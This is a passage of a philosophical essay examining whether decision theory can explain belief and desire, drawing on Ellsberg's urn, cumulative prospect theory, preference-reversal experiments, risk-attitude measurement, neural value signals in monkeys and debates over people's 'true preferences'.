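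This example also shows how the approach can go wrong. If we see her carrying an umbrella in bright sunshine, we can call it rational by assuming that thinking lowers her utility by 2. If she starts leaving it at home, we can say that thinking now lowers her utility by less. Almost any behaviour is the best possible under some set of limits, so we learn nothing from the fit if we chose the limits to produce it. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a similar complaint in 2012 about psychological theories that treat the mind as an ideal statistician, many of which they regarded as just-so stories.

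The solution is to measure the limits separately. We could time how long the walker takes to think about the weather, or find out how much she would pay to avoid a short delay, and then predict when she will rely on habit. The two models make different predictions about well-trained animals, which shows that theories of this kind can make risky predictions. The objection therefore applies to how people use resource rationality more than to the idea itself.

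### What a process is for

It is less clear what it means for a process to have maximising as its *aim*. A habit doesn't intend anything. People designed cash registers to add, but nobody designed the walker's habits, so we need some other account of what the habits are for.

On one common account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but animals have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive, so pumping is the function. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving offspring, and the walker's utility for staying dry doesn't measure that. If this account applies to habits, her processes might have the function of maximising something other than her utility.

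We could instead appeal to her own history and say that her habit is for getting the rewards that produced it. But if rewards and preferences differ, as in Butterfill's case of bananas and chocolate, her habit may have been leading her towards something other than what she most wants. And if habits strengthen through repetition alone, rewards can explain them only indirectly, through the earlier choices that the person repeated.

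The philosopher Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system that we want to explain. By this definition, we can easily say that habits have the function of helping a person maximise utility, since we only need to be interested in how she does it. But the claim is rather weak, because if we chose instead to explain how she annoys her colleagues, her habits would have the function of helping her do that too.

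The most promising answer combines natural selection with preference. Perhaps animals that could pursue whatever they came to want left more offspring, on average, than animals with fixed responses. Selection would then have given them processes whose function is to satisfy their preferences, even though some preferences, such as a taste for chocolate, don't lead to more offspring. This hypothesis is plausible, but we can't establish it from the axioms and a record of someone's choices.

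### How much the reply explains

Even if both processes have the same aim, only planning contains beliefs and desires. The walker's stored value of 4 for leaving her umbrella could have come from a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 10, or from an outcome that was always worth 4. The stored number therefore can't be separated into how likely she thought rain was and how much she minded it, and a habit that ignores value doesn't store even that number. Planning uses separate estimates of how likely each outcome is and how good it would be.

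So when we use decision theory to say what the walker believes about rain, we have to add to the computational description a fact about implementation, namely which process contains something that plays the role of a belief. In *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?*, Butterfill accepts that characterising belief and desire requires both the computational theory and at least some idea of how the details could work. The theory of habit supplies some of these details, but he thinks we lack a matching account of the goal-directed process, which presumably calculates expected utility in some way and may take short cuts of its own. Daw and colleagues suggest that it might plan a few steps ahead and then rely on stored values for the rest. A single decision could then depend partly on the walker's present desires and partly on stored values that no longer reflect them.

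This concession seems acceptable. The reply still answers the argument from habits, since a theory can describe what a system is for even when the system sometimes fails. But on this reply, decision theory alone can't explain belief and desire. The explanation also needs an account of function and a description of planning, and either could be wrong.

The reply is also more convincing for some failures than for others. It works well for the hurried walker, because her habit saves her a few seconds on a morning when seconds matter. It is harder to defend when people break the axioms with only two options, all the relevant numbers in front of them and plenty of time to think. Anyone who attributes those choices to a short cut has to explain what it saves.

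## Choices that break the axioms

The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the best-known example of people breaking the axioms when they have only two options and plenty of time to think. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportion. Before someone draws a ball at random, we choose between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
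|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | nothing | nothing |
| B | nothing | $100 | nothing |
| C | $100 | nothing | $100 |
| D | nothing | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose A over B and D over C, but no probabilities give both chosen bets the higher expected utility. Let winning $100 have a utility of 1 and winning nothing a utility of 0, so that the expected utility of each bet is the probability of winning it. If A is better than B, P(red) must be greater than P(black). If D is better than C, P(black) + P(yellow) must be greater than P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) must be greater than P(red).

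Suppose someone guesses that there are 20 black balls and 40 yellow ones. She should choose A, which has 30 winning balls to B's 20, and C, which has 70 to D's 60. If she guesses 40 black and 20 yellow, she should choose B and D. If she guesses 30 of each, she should be indifferent both times. No guess would make her prefer both A and D. Changing her utilities can't explain that preference either, because every bet has the same two possible results.

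In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg concluded that we can't infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly. But he also described the behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and said that it fits a simple rule. For example, someone might average her best guess at the number of winning balls with the smallest number there could be. If her best guess is 30 black and 30 yellow, A scores 30, B scores 15, C scores 45 and D scores 60, so she chooses A over B and D over C.

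### Deliberate choices and expected utility

Butterfill's second argument against decision theory uses Ellsberg's urn and doesn't depend on habits. Dickinson's informal description of the goal-directed process is enough to distinguish it from habit, but not to predict what someone will do when she is unsure of several things and wants several others. The urn counts against the obvious proposal, that the process computes expected utility, because people who bet on it choose "A" and "D", which doesn't maximise expected utility. These choices are goal-directed if any choices are, since the problem is unfamiliar, people are thinking about it, and no past reward has trained them to answer this way.

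Limiting decision theory to goal-directed processes therefore doesn't help. Davidson's interpreter also can't easily dismiss the choices as slips, because Ellsberg thought that many reasonable people did not want to conform to Savage's axioms in these situations.

We could describe the outcomes more finely. Perhaps people dislike betting when they don't know the odds, so that winning B is worse than winning A. If this unease lowers the expected utility of B and C by 0.1, and she thinks each colour equally likely, the four bets are worth about 0.33, 0.23, 0.57 and 0.67, so she prefers A to B and D to C. Pettit's rule allows this finer description because people care about the unease. But Savage's theorem would then require preferences about another impossible act, one that produces "winning $100 at unknown odds" whichever ball is drawn.

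The other reply was that expected utility describes what the process is for, and that failures come from its limits. We then need to know which limit is responsible. The effort of thinking is unlikely to be the one, at least for a related departure from the theory, people's tendency to overvalue small chances of winning. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) describes experiments in which Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata paid students in Beijing about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even then, the students valued a 5 per cent chance of a prize at three times its expected value. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the effort of thinking can't explain such results.

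A more promising candidate is that people distinguish poorly between levels of likelihood, especially when they don't know the odds. In *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, Wakker suggests that such limits account for part of how people choose when probabilities are unknown. If so, a defender of the computational description could count part of the misfit as an implementation detail. But poor discrimination between likelihoods wouldn't explain why someone who sees no reason to favour either colour would pay to avoid betting on black.

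### Cumulative prospect theory

Perhaps we should keep a formal theory but replace expected utility with something that fits people's choices better. The leading candidate is cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory. Tversky and Kahneman wanted it to explain, among other things, choices like those of 156 money managers at a workshop. The managers first chose between $25,000 for certain and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. Sixty-eight per cent took the certain money.

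Tversky and Kahneman then changed both options so that they paid nothing if the index rose by less than 30 points. The independence axiom implies that this shouldn't affect anyone's choice, because the change was the same for both options. But 77 per cent now took the option that might pay $75,000, and 53 per cent of the managers switched from the safer option to the riskier one.

In the theory, a value function measures gains and losses from a reference point, such as the person's present wealth, and a weighting function turns probabilities into decision weights. Tversky and Kahneman estimated both functions from the choices of 25 graduate students. The median results were:

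v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

The 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The weighting function raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. For gains, it turns 0.05 into about 0.13, 0.5 into 0.42 and 0.95 into 0.79.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the theory with a game in which you roll a die once. If the number is even, you win that many dollars, and if it is odd, you lose that many. The average result is a gain of 50 cents. The weight of each gain is the weight w given to the chance of winning at least that much, minus the weight given to the chance of winning more. You have a 1/3 chance of winning at least $4 and a 1/6 chance of winning more, so the weight of winning $4 is w(1/3) − w(1/6) = 0.336 − 0.239 = 0.097. We calculate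 the weight of each loss in the same way, using the chances of losing at least that much and of losing more.

| Result | Value | Decision weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $6 | 4.84 | 0.239 | 1.16 |
| Win $4 | 3.39 | 0.097 | 0.33 |
| Win $2 | 1.84 | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| Lose $1 | −2.25 | 0.105 | −0.24 |
| Lose $3 | −5.92 | 0.119 | −0.70 |
| Lose $5 | −9.27 | 0.231 | −2.14 |

The total is about −1.4. Staying out is worth 0, so someone with these functions refuses to play, even though she would gain on average.

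The formula fits the students' median values fairly well. It gives $37 for a 50 per cent chance of $100 and $77 for a 95 per cent chance, while the medians were $36 and $78. It does worse for a 5 per cent chance, giving $10 when the median was $14. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that the theory would be accurate in detail, and suspected that the weights depend on how the options are described. They thought a more flexible theory might lose more in predictive power than it gained in realism.

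### Are decision weights beliefs?

Butterfill doubts that we can use cumulative prospect theory to say what beliefs and desires are, even if it describes choices better than expected utility does. We could take its value function to stand for desire and its decision weights for belief, but Butterfill asks whether belief and desire appear in the theory at all.

Decision weights may not measure how likely a person thinks an outcome is. Someone who gives heads a weight of 0.42 in a fair coin toss will still say that heads and tails are equally likely. As Wakker points out, a person may give a 0.001 chance a weight of 0.01 without thinking that it is ten times as likely as it is. She may know the probability and let it influence her more than expected utility theory allows.

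Richard Zeckhauser gives the example of someone who must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun but can first pay to have one bullet removed. Most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, even though everyone can see that both changes lower the probability of death by 1/6. So the weights can't just be beliefs. When an experimenter states the odds, the theory assumes that people believe them.

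The other answer is that a decision weight contains a belief, which we can separate from the rest. In *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Tversky (1998) ask people how likely an event is, then apply prospect theory's weighting function to the answer as though it were a stated probability. But this method takes people's beliefs from what they say, and Tversky and Kahneman note abundant evidence that people's judgements of probability don't obey the laws of probability.

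Wakker's method uses only choices. Suppose the walker is indifferent between "$100 if it rains" and a 40 per cent chance of $100. Whatever weighting function she has, it must give both bets the same weight, so the belief component of her weight for rain is 0.4. With the median weighting function, the weight itself is 0.37. In general:

decision weight of an event = w(belief component of the event)

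This is close to what Ramsey wanted, and it doesn't require her to maximise expected utility. However, it assumes she believes the stated 40 per cent, whereas Ramsey's method began without any known beliefs. It also assumes she would rank the bets the same way if we asked differently, which preference reversals make doubtful.

Another of Ellsberg's examples causes more trouble. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. Suppose someone finds a bet on either colour from the unknown urn exactly as good as a 40 per cent chance of the same prize. Her belief components for red and black add up to 0.8, although one of the two colours is certain to be drawn. Wakker accepts that the component then can't be belief alone, and suggests adding another stage for how much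 she likes or dislikes the source of the uncertainty.

Ramsey's method gives a more sensible answer at first. She doesn't care which colour wins the prize, so red has a probability of 1/2 in the unknown urn, as it does in the known one. But if she maximised expected utility, she would then be indifferent between the urns, and she isn't. We can't tell from her bets alone whether she has the same degree of belief in both cases but dislikes betting on one of the urns, or has no definite degree of belief about the unknown urn.

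The three-colour urn is even harder for Wakker's method to handle. Someone might treat black and yellow as 25 per cent chances each, but treat "black or yellow" as a 2/3 chance because she knows that 60 balls are one or the other. His theorem doesn't allow a combined chance to exceed the sum of the separate chances in this way. Wakker reports that Tversky regarded the example as one of the exceptions that most laws about uncertainty have.

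Belief and desire may also be less separate than decision theory assumes. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, argues that people's judgements of how likely something is can depend on how good or bad its consequences would be. For instance, an engineer might treat a flood as more likely than the records suggest because underestimating the risk would be much worse than overestimating it. If she actually believes the flood is more likely, and isn't just acting cautiously, we can't measure her beliefs by assuming they are independent of her desires.

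A better predictor of choices can help us say what belief is, but only if we can show that part of it behaves like a belief. For example, that part should change with the evidence but not with the prizes.

### How well the models predict

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compares theories of choice. The researchers collected people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier set. They used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to find the best version of each theory. For expected utility, a network learned the shape of the utility function, and the model weighted the utilities by the stated probabilities. They trained each model on about nine tenths of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

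| Model | Pairs where it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| A mixture of classic theories | 84.15% |
| An unconstrained neural network | 84.81% |

Expected utility does surprisingly well here, given that it closely fitted few of Dembo and colleagues' subjects. This is partly because these figures concern what most people chose, so individual differences can cancel out. The measure also ignores how large the majority was. Peterson and colleagues mainly compared the models by how accurately they predicted the proportion of people choosing each gamble, and the models ranked in much the same order.

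Prospect theory's advantage is less than one percentage point. Its cumulative version did better than the original on small datasets but slightly worse on the full dataset. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which is impossible in any theory that gives each option a fixed utility. The unconstrained network made the best predictions but offered little psychological insight.

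Peterson and colleagues therefore built the mixture model, which is nearly as accurate and easier to understand. It has two utility functions, one of which gives extra importance to losses, and two weighting functions, one of which leaves probabilities almost unchanged. The outcomes on offer largely determine how the model combines these functions. This suggests hypotheses about people, such as that the possibility of a loss changes how they treat probabilities, but researchers would still need to test whether anything in people corresponds to the way the model combines the functions.

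Centaur predicts far more kinds of choice but explains less about them. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it by training an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. On people whose data they had held back from training, it beat specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. Its average error, measured as negative log-likelihood, was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models, which is roughly like giving people's actual responses a probability of 64 per cent instead of 57 per cent. Centaur also outperformed a specialised model when the researchers changed the story around a task from the training data, and when they added a third option to a task that had only two in the training data.

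Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms of thought. They argue that it could learn equally well from data no human would produce, such as memories that get easier to recall as time passes. The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest told The New York Times (2025) that prediction was "a red herring". Binz and colleagues answer that an accurate model can guide the search for a theory. In an experiment on choosing between products, they looked at choices that Centaur predicted and a simple rule missed, then revised the rule until it fitted about as well as Centaur. Centaur was useful in this search, but the revised rule provides the explanation. We learn nothing about what a subject believed about the products from the fact that Centaur predicted her choice.

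### How much error is too much

When we use decision theory to predict choices, how much error we can tolerate depends on what the errors cost. Over 10,000 pairs like those in the test, the unconstrained network would predict the popular choice correctly about 340 more times than expected utility would. The better model is therefore worth up to £340 to a company that loses £1 per mistake, and up to £340,000 to one that loses £1,000.

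It also matters where the errors occur. If utility flattens as people get richer, as economists usually assume, expected utility theory predicts that people will value a 5 per cent chance of $100 at less than $5, but the median student valued it at $14. A lottery company that relied on this prediction would wrongly conclude that nobody would buy its tickets. It could assume a utility curve that steepens over some range of wealth, as Friedman and Savage did, or use prospect theory as an as-if model.

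An error rate could not settle whether expected utility helps explain people's beliefs and desires. Suppose two people both choose A and D from the urn with three colours. Nadia thinks that black and yellow are equally likely and dislikes unknown odds. Omar thinks only that the probability of black is somewhere between 0 and 2/3, and he chooses cautiously. Expected utility's predictions are wrong in the same way for both. But Nadia has a degree of belief of 1/3 in black, which the theory could help us understand if we added something about her dislike of unknown odds, while Omar has no such degree of belief for the theory to describe.

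The walker who habitually takes her umbrella on wet mornings is the opposite case, because decision theory predicts her action correctly even though she doesn't act on a belief.

The elucidatory use can therefore succeed despite many wrong predictions, provided we have evidence that the person has the beliefs and desires in question and can say what else affected the choice. It fails if the person lacks those beliefs and desires, however good the predictions are. But we can attribute only so much to other influences. If a dislike of unknown odds affects nearly every decision people make without knowing the odds, it is part of how beliefs and desires normally lead to action, and an account of what beliefs and desires are has to include it.

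## Whether people have stable preferences to describe

Omar had no definite degree of belief about the black balls, so decision theory had nothing to describe. The psychologist Nick Chater thinks people lack definite desires too, even in ordinary life. In *The Mind is Flat* (2018), he argues that nobody has ever been guided by inner beliefs or desires, and that we make up our thoughts and reasons as we need them. Butterfill's *Dual Process Theory Opposes Decision Theory?* lists this as a last possible response to the argument from habits. If Chater is right, there are no beliefs or desires for decision theory to explain.

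Chater's clearest example is how people balance risk against reward. Psychologists have found this very hard to measure, and he argues that this is because "there are no risk preferences to measure". He says the same about how we weigh the present against the future and how altruistic we are. A forecaster could accept all this and still use utilities as convenient parameters, but someone who wants to explain desires would have nothing left to explain. The best-known experiments that seem to support Chater are almost fifty years older than his book.

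### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to compare bets in two ways. In each pair, one bet offered a very good chance of a modest prize and the other a smaller chance of a large one. This was one of the pairs:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
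|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose whether they would rather play a safer bet or a long shot in each of six pairs. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket for each bet if they owned one. If a student has a single utility for each bet and likes having more money, she should ask more for the bet she chose. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they asked more for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they asked more for the safer bet only 6 per cent of the time.

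The subjects had rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. When they chose the safer bet, the average rating was just over 3, whether or not they later reversed that preference, so they weren't simply indifferent between the bets.

Asking for buying prices weakened the effect. In the second experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay for each bet, and they reversed 51 per cent of their choices of the safer bet. They also reversed 27 per cent of their choices of the long shot, which looks more like general inconsistency. Selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 more than the bets' expected winnings, but buying prices were slightly below the expected winnings.

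In the third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They went through the choices and the prices three times, and before each final answer the experimenter reminded them of their earlier ones. After a student named a selling price, the wheel produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the experimenter bought the bet for the amount offered. The student's price therefore affected whether the sale happened but not how much he received, so he did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to him. The students still reversed 56 per cent of their choices of the safer bet.

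One student chose the safer bet over the long shot all three times, but priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed him, he said he was satisfied with his choices and his prices. If he would also have paid 550 points for the long shot, the experimenter could have sold it to him, let him swap it for the safer bet, and bought that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points without playing either bet.

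Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same pattern in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and tested many explanations, such as that people don't take imaginary bets seriously. Subjects without real stakes reversed 56 per cent of their choices of the safer bet, and subjects with real stakes reversed 70 per cent. But subjects with real stakes also chose the safer bet less often, so these reversals made up about a quarter of all choices in both groups. Real stakes didn't remove the effect, but it is doubtful that they made it stronger.

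Reversals are more common in some experiments than in others. Collins and James (2015) point out that reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes of method, but that James Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went in both directions about equally often, as we would expect from random mistakes.

A person who names a price has to answer in dollars, which seems to draw her attention to the dollars in the bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that she starts with the prize and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In their second experiment, the relative size of the prizes affected only people's prices, and the difference between the possible losses affected only their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, also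 conclude that reversals come mainly from the method of asking, and especially from the overpricing of long shots.

A forecaster who knows whether people will be choosing or pricing can predict the reversals quite well. It is harder to say which answer gives the person's utilities. Pricing seems to exaggerate the prize, so we might trust the choices instead, but choosing has its own pattern of attention, and we would need a reason to call that pattern correct.

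Everyone in the experiments still preferred winning to losing and more money to less, and the explanation of the reversals relies on these preferences. But they seem to have lacked a settled ranking of complicated bets.

### Explaining choices without preferences

Chater, Johansson and Hall (2011), in *The non-existence of risk attitude*, mention preference reversals but rely more on other evidence, including how the range of options affects choices. People offered several gambles tend to pick one a little below the middle of the range, whether the gambles all have low risks and low returns or are all much riskier.

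Suppose an adviser asks someone to put 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of her savings into shares, and she chooses 20. Another adviser offers her 50, 60, 70 or 80 per cent, and she chooses 60. If she has an ideal level of risk and likes options less the further they are from it, her first choice puts the ideal at 25 per cent or lower. She should then have taken 50 per cent from the second adviser, since it was the closest option. Choosing 60 instead puts her ideal at 55 per cent or more, so no single ideal fits both choices.

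The other evidence comes from experiments on *choice blindness*, in which people choose which of two faces they find more attractive and the experimenter uses a conjuring trick to hand them the other one. Most don't notice, and they readily explain why they chose a face they had rejected. When they see the pair again, they tend to choose the face they had defended. Chater and colleagues also cite an unfinished study in which people didn't notice false reports of how much risk they had accepted, and then changed their later choices to match.

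Paul Slovic suggested that people construct their preferences while deciding. Chater and colleagues go further and leave preferences out. On their account, we copy what other people do and what we have done before, or choose whatever fits our explanation of our earlier choices, so we are consistent only among similar choices. Someone may treat one unpasteurised cheese much like another, but nothing connects her attitude to cheese with her attitude to paragliding.

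In his review *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, Jason Collins admires the book but disputes its main claim. Two of the experiments it cites failed to replicate, including one in which a small American flag on a screen supposedly changed people's political attitudes for eight months. He also objects that identical twins have similar attitudes to risk even when they grow up apart, which can't be because they copied each other or remember the same experiences.

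Choice blindness is good evidence that people often invent reasons for their choices afterwards. But someone can be wrong about why she chose a face and still have chosen it because she liked it. The later choices are more troubling because they suggest that a false belief about what we chose can change what we like. But a preference that changes easily is still a preference while it lasts. If the walker starts to mind getting wet only when she looks at the sky, that desire can cause her to take her umbrella.

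Decision theory could describe such a short-lived desire, but we might not be able to measure it. Ramsey's method requires a series of comparisons, and the person's desires have to stay the same until she has finished. If each question changes them, her answers won't describe a single set of desires.

### What holds together across measures

If people have attitudes to risk, different measures of those attitudes should roughly agree about who is cautious. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, who spent a day completing 39 measures of three kinds. Some asked people to describe themselves, for example whether they generally take risks. Others asked about real activities such as smoking, drinking and gambling. The rest were tasks, mostly for money,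 in which people chose between lotteries or decided how far to inflate a balloon that might burst. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures.

The table gives average correlations, for which 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

| Kind of measure | With other measures of the same kind | With the same measure six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | 0.20 | 0.68 |
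| Reports of risky activities | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 |

The tasks hardly agreed with one another. Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from most to least daring on each task, and people's average ranks were almost what random shuffling would produce. The tasks also correlated on average only 0.06 with self-descriptions and 0.03 with reports of risky activities. Correcting for measurement error, which lowers correlations, didn't close the gap.

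People who described themselves as daring in one part of life did tend to describe themselves that way in others, and to smoke, drink or gamble more. Frey and colleagues summarised this as a general factor, a single score for each person, much as psychologists summarise performance on many mental tests as general intelligence. The score was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months. But it accounted for only about 19 per cent of the variation in all the results, and for almost none of the variation in the task results.

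Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful that there is one thing to measure. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, they examined 358 measures and data from 579,114 people. They estimated that about 60 per cent of the difference between people was more than random error for self-descriptions and reported activities, but only 25 per cent for tasks. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different kinds it was about 0.1 or less. The measures' unreliability explained very little of this disagreement.

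The tasks may measure something other than a taste for risk. Some are hard to understand, some test arithmetic, and the stakes may be too small for anyone to care. Self-descriptions have problems too. They may agree partly because people think of the same few episodes from their lives each time. Reported activities depend on a taste for risk, but also on opportunity (someone without a car can't drive dangerously) and addiction.

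These results are evidence that something stable lies behind people's attitudes to risk, but they give much less support for identifying those attitudes with utilities. Ramsey's method, like most ways of measuring utility, uses choices between gambles, and those were among the measures that agreed least. The stable score also isn't a utility. Someone may call herself a risk-taker because she loves excitement, because she doesn't much mind being hurt or because she thinks accidents are unlikely. In decision theory, the first two reasons are facts about her utilities and the third is about her probabilities.

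People can have utilities without having a general attitude to risk. Someone might want money in one way and adventure in another, with a definite strength of desire for each. A mismatch between how they play a balloon game and how they answer a question about skiing wouldn't count against this. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments are a more serious problem for the claim that people have utilities, because two ways of asking about the same bet gave conflicting answers.

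### Looking for value in the brain

We might avoid these difficulties by finding utilities in the brain. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple, we can say that a drop of grape is worth three times as much to it as a drop of apple, and calculate a value for any offer.

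Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer. Others followed the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, so they would respond equally to one drop of grape and three of apple. A third group fired according to which juice the monkey had chosen. These responses didn't depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey had to move its eyes.

A neuron's activity can rise with value without the brain using that activity to choose. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tested whether the brain does use it by passing electric currents through the same area. A strong current made the monkeys' choices more erratic, as though it had interfered with valuing or comparing the juices.

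They also tested a more specific prediction with a weak current. Neurons for the two juices lie mixed together, so a current should excite both kinds. Each neuron's range of firing rates covers the range of values on offer for its juice. Suppose the grape offers in a session are worth up to 6 units and the apple offers up to 3, and neurons for both have a range of 30 extra spikes a second. One extra spike then stands for 0.2 units of grape but only 0.1 of apple. If the current adds five spikes to both, the value of grape should rise by 1 unit and that of apple by 0.5, so the monkey should choose grape more often. The monkeys did choose the juice with the larger range of values more often.

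This is strong evidence that activity in this area affects such choices, roughly as we would expect if it carried values. But Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not store economic values there or anywhere else. Economists infer value from choices, so an animal can choose as if it compared values without doing so. Many other things also rise and fall with the value of a reward, including the animal's attention. And an animal could learn directly what to do in each situation, without working out what each option is worth.

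The newest evidence about learning, Greenstreet and colleagues' finding of a dopamine signal that doesn't track value, gives this last suggestion some support. But a finding about habits in mice doesn't explain how the current affected the monkeys. The stimulation experiments seem to be the best evidence on either side for choices between familiar juices, but they don't show whether people have stored values for flats, pensions or careers.

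Even a perfect neural measure of value would answer only part of the elucidatory question. It would combine how likely an outcome is with how good it is, as the walker's stored value for leaving her umbrella does, so we couldn't infer her belief about rain from the measure alone.

A neural measure also couldn't show by itself that preferences are stable. Suppose a signal was higher for the safer bet when people chose between two bets, and higher for the long shot when they priced them. We would learn a lot about what causes preference reversals, but we still couldn't say which bet people really preferred. Failing to find such a signal wouldn't prove that people have no utilities either, because whatever plays the role of a utility might be spread across many parts of the brain.

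### True preferences and mistakes

Welfare economists traditionally judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer. If people's preferences depend on how someone asks about them, economists have to decide which preferences count.

In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden (2015) gives the example of people ordering snacks for delivery at a fixed time a week later. Those who are hungry when they order are more likely to ask for something filling and unhealthy, although their hunger now doesn't affect how hungry they will be next week. Many behavioural economists would say that each person has a true preference, which hunger distorts. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for instance, want to help people do better by their own standards. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental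 abilities and complete self-control. Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to recover these true preferences *preference purification*.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this treats each of us as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent always knows what it prefers, but it can act only through the shell, which makes mistakes. Nobody explains how the inner agent reaches its preferences, and the assumption that it would always reach a preference is especially doubtful. Someone who reasoned perfectly might avoid inconsistent rankings and still have no answer about whether a Mars bar is better for her than an apple.

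Sugden looks for a psychological process that could be the inner agent, and finds none. Hungry people pay more attention to how filling a snack is, and people who aren't hungry pay more attention to how healthy it is. This attention is part of how people decide, so we can't remove it to see what preferences are left. We would instead have to say how much attention to each quality is correct.

Giving equal attention to each quality doesn't settle the answer, because the result depends on how we count the qualities. Suppose someone gives a Mars bar 9 for energy and 3 for health, and an apple 4 and 7. With equal attention to both qualities, the Mars bar wins by an average of 6 to 5.5. But health might include both fitness and weight. If we count these separately and she gives each the same score she gave health, the Mars bar averages (9 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 5 and the apple averages (4 + 7 + 7) / 3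 = 6, so the apple wins even though nothing about her has changed.

This is a good argument against the claim that people have a true preference about everything, but it doesn't show that people never make mistakes. If someone orders a snack because she wrongly believes it contains no nuts, we know what she wanted and why she failed to get it.

To identify even a simple mistake, we need to know how the person made her choice. Grüne-Yanoff (2022) argues that dispositions and causal roles therefore can't give welfare economists everything they need. He distinguishes an algebraic level of description from an algorithmic one, which covers the mental processes and representations that produce the behaviour, and argues that welfare economists need the algorithmic level to judge which choices are errors.

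Suppose two customers in a cafeteria both take the cake at the front of the counter, and both would take the fruit if it were there instead. The first never noticed what was further back. The second saw everything, didn't much mind which she had, and took whatever was nearest. They have the same dispositions, at least across these two layouts, but only the first may have missed something she wanted more. That difference depends on what Butterfill calls implementation details.

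Grüne-Yanoff and Sugden could both be right. We may need to study how someone made a choice to find out whether they made a mistake, and still discover that the process doesn't separate cleanly into correct reasoning and error.

### Preferences without precise values

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that the inner rational agent is implausible, but points out that economists don't need it. They could say that purified preferences are the ones a person *ought* to have, given her underlying desires and the requirement to be consistent. Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that people ought to satisfy the axioms, but objects that a person could often do so in several ways, and that nothing about the person settles which is right.

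Suppose someone can't decide between two flats. The first is small, close to nature and a medium commute from work. The second is bigger and has a shorter commute, but is far from nature. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a square metre to the second flat should make her prefer it, since she likes space. But she may still be unable to decide. The second flat's building has flats of many sizes, and the largest is clearly better than the first flat. Expected utility theory implies that there is an exact size at which a flat in that building becomes better than the first, but her desires for space, nature and a short commute may not determine one.

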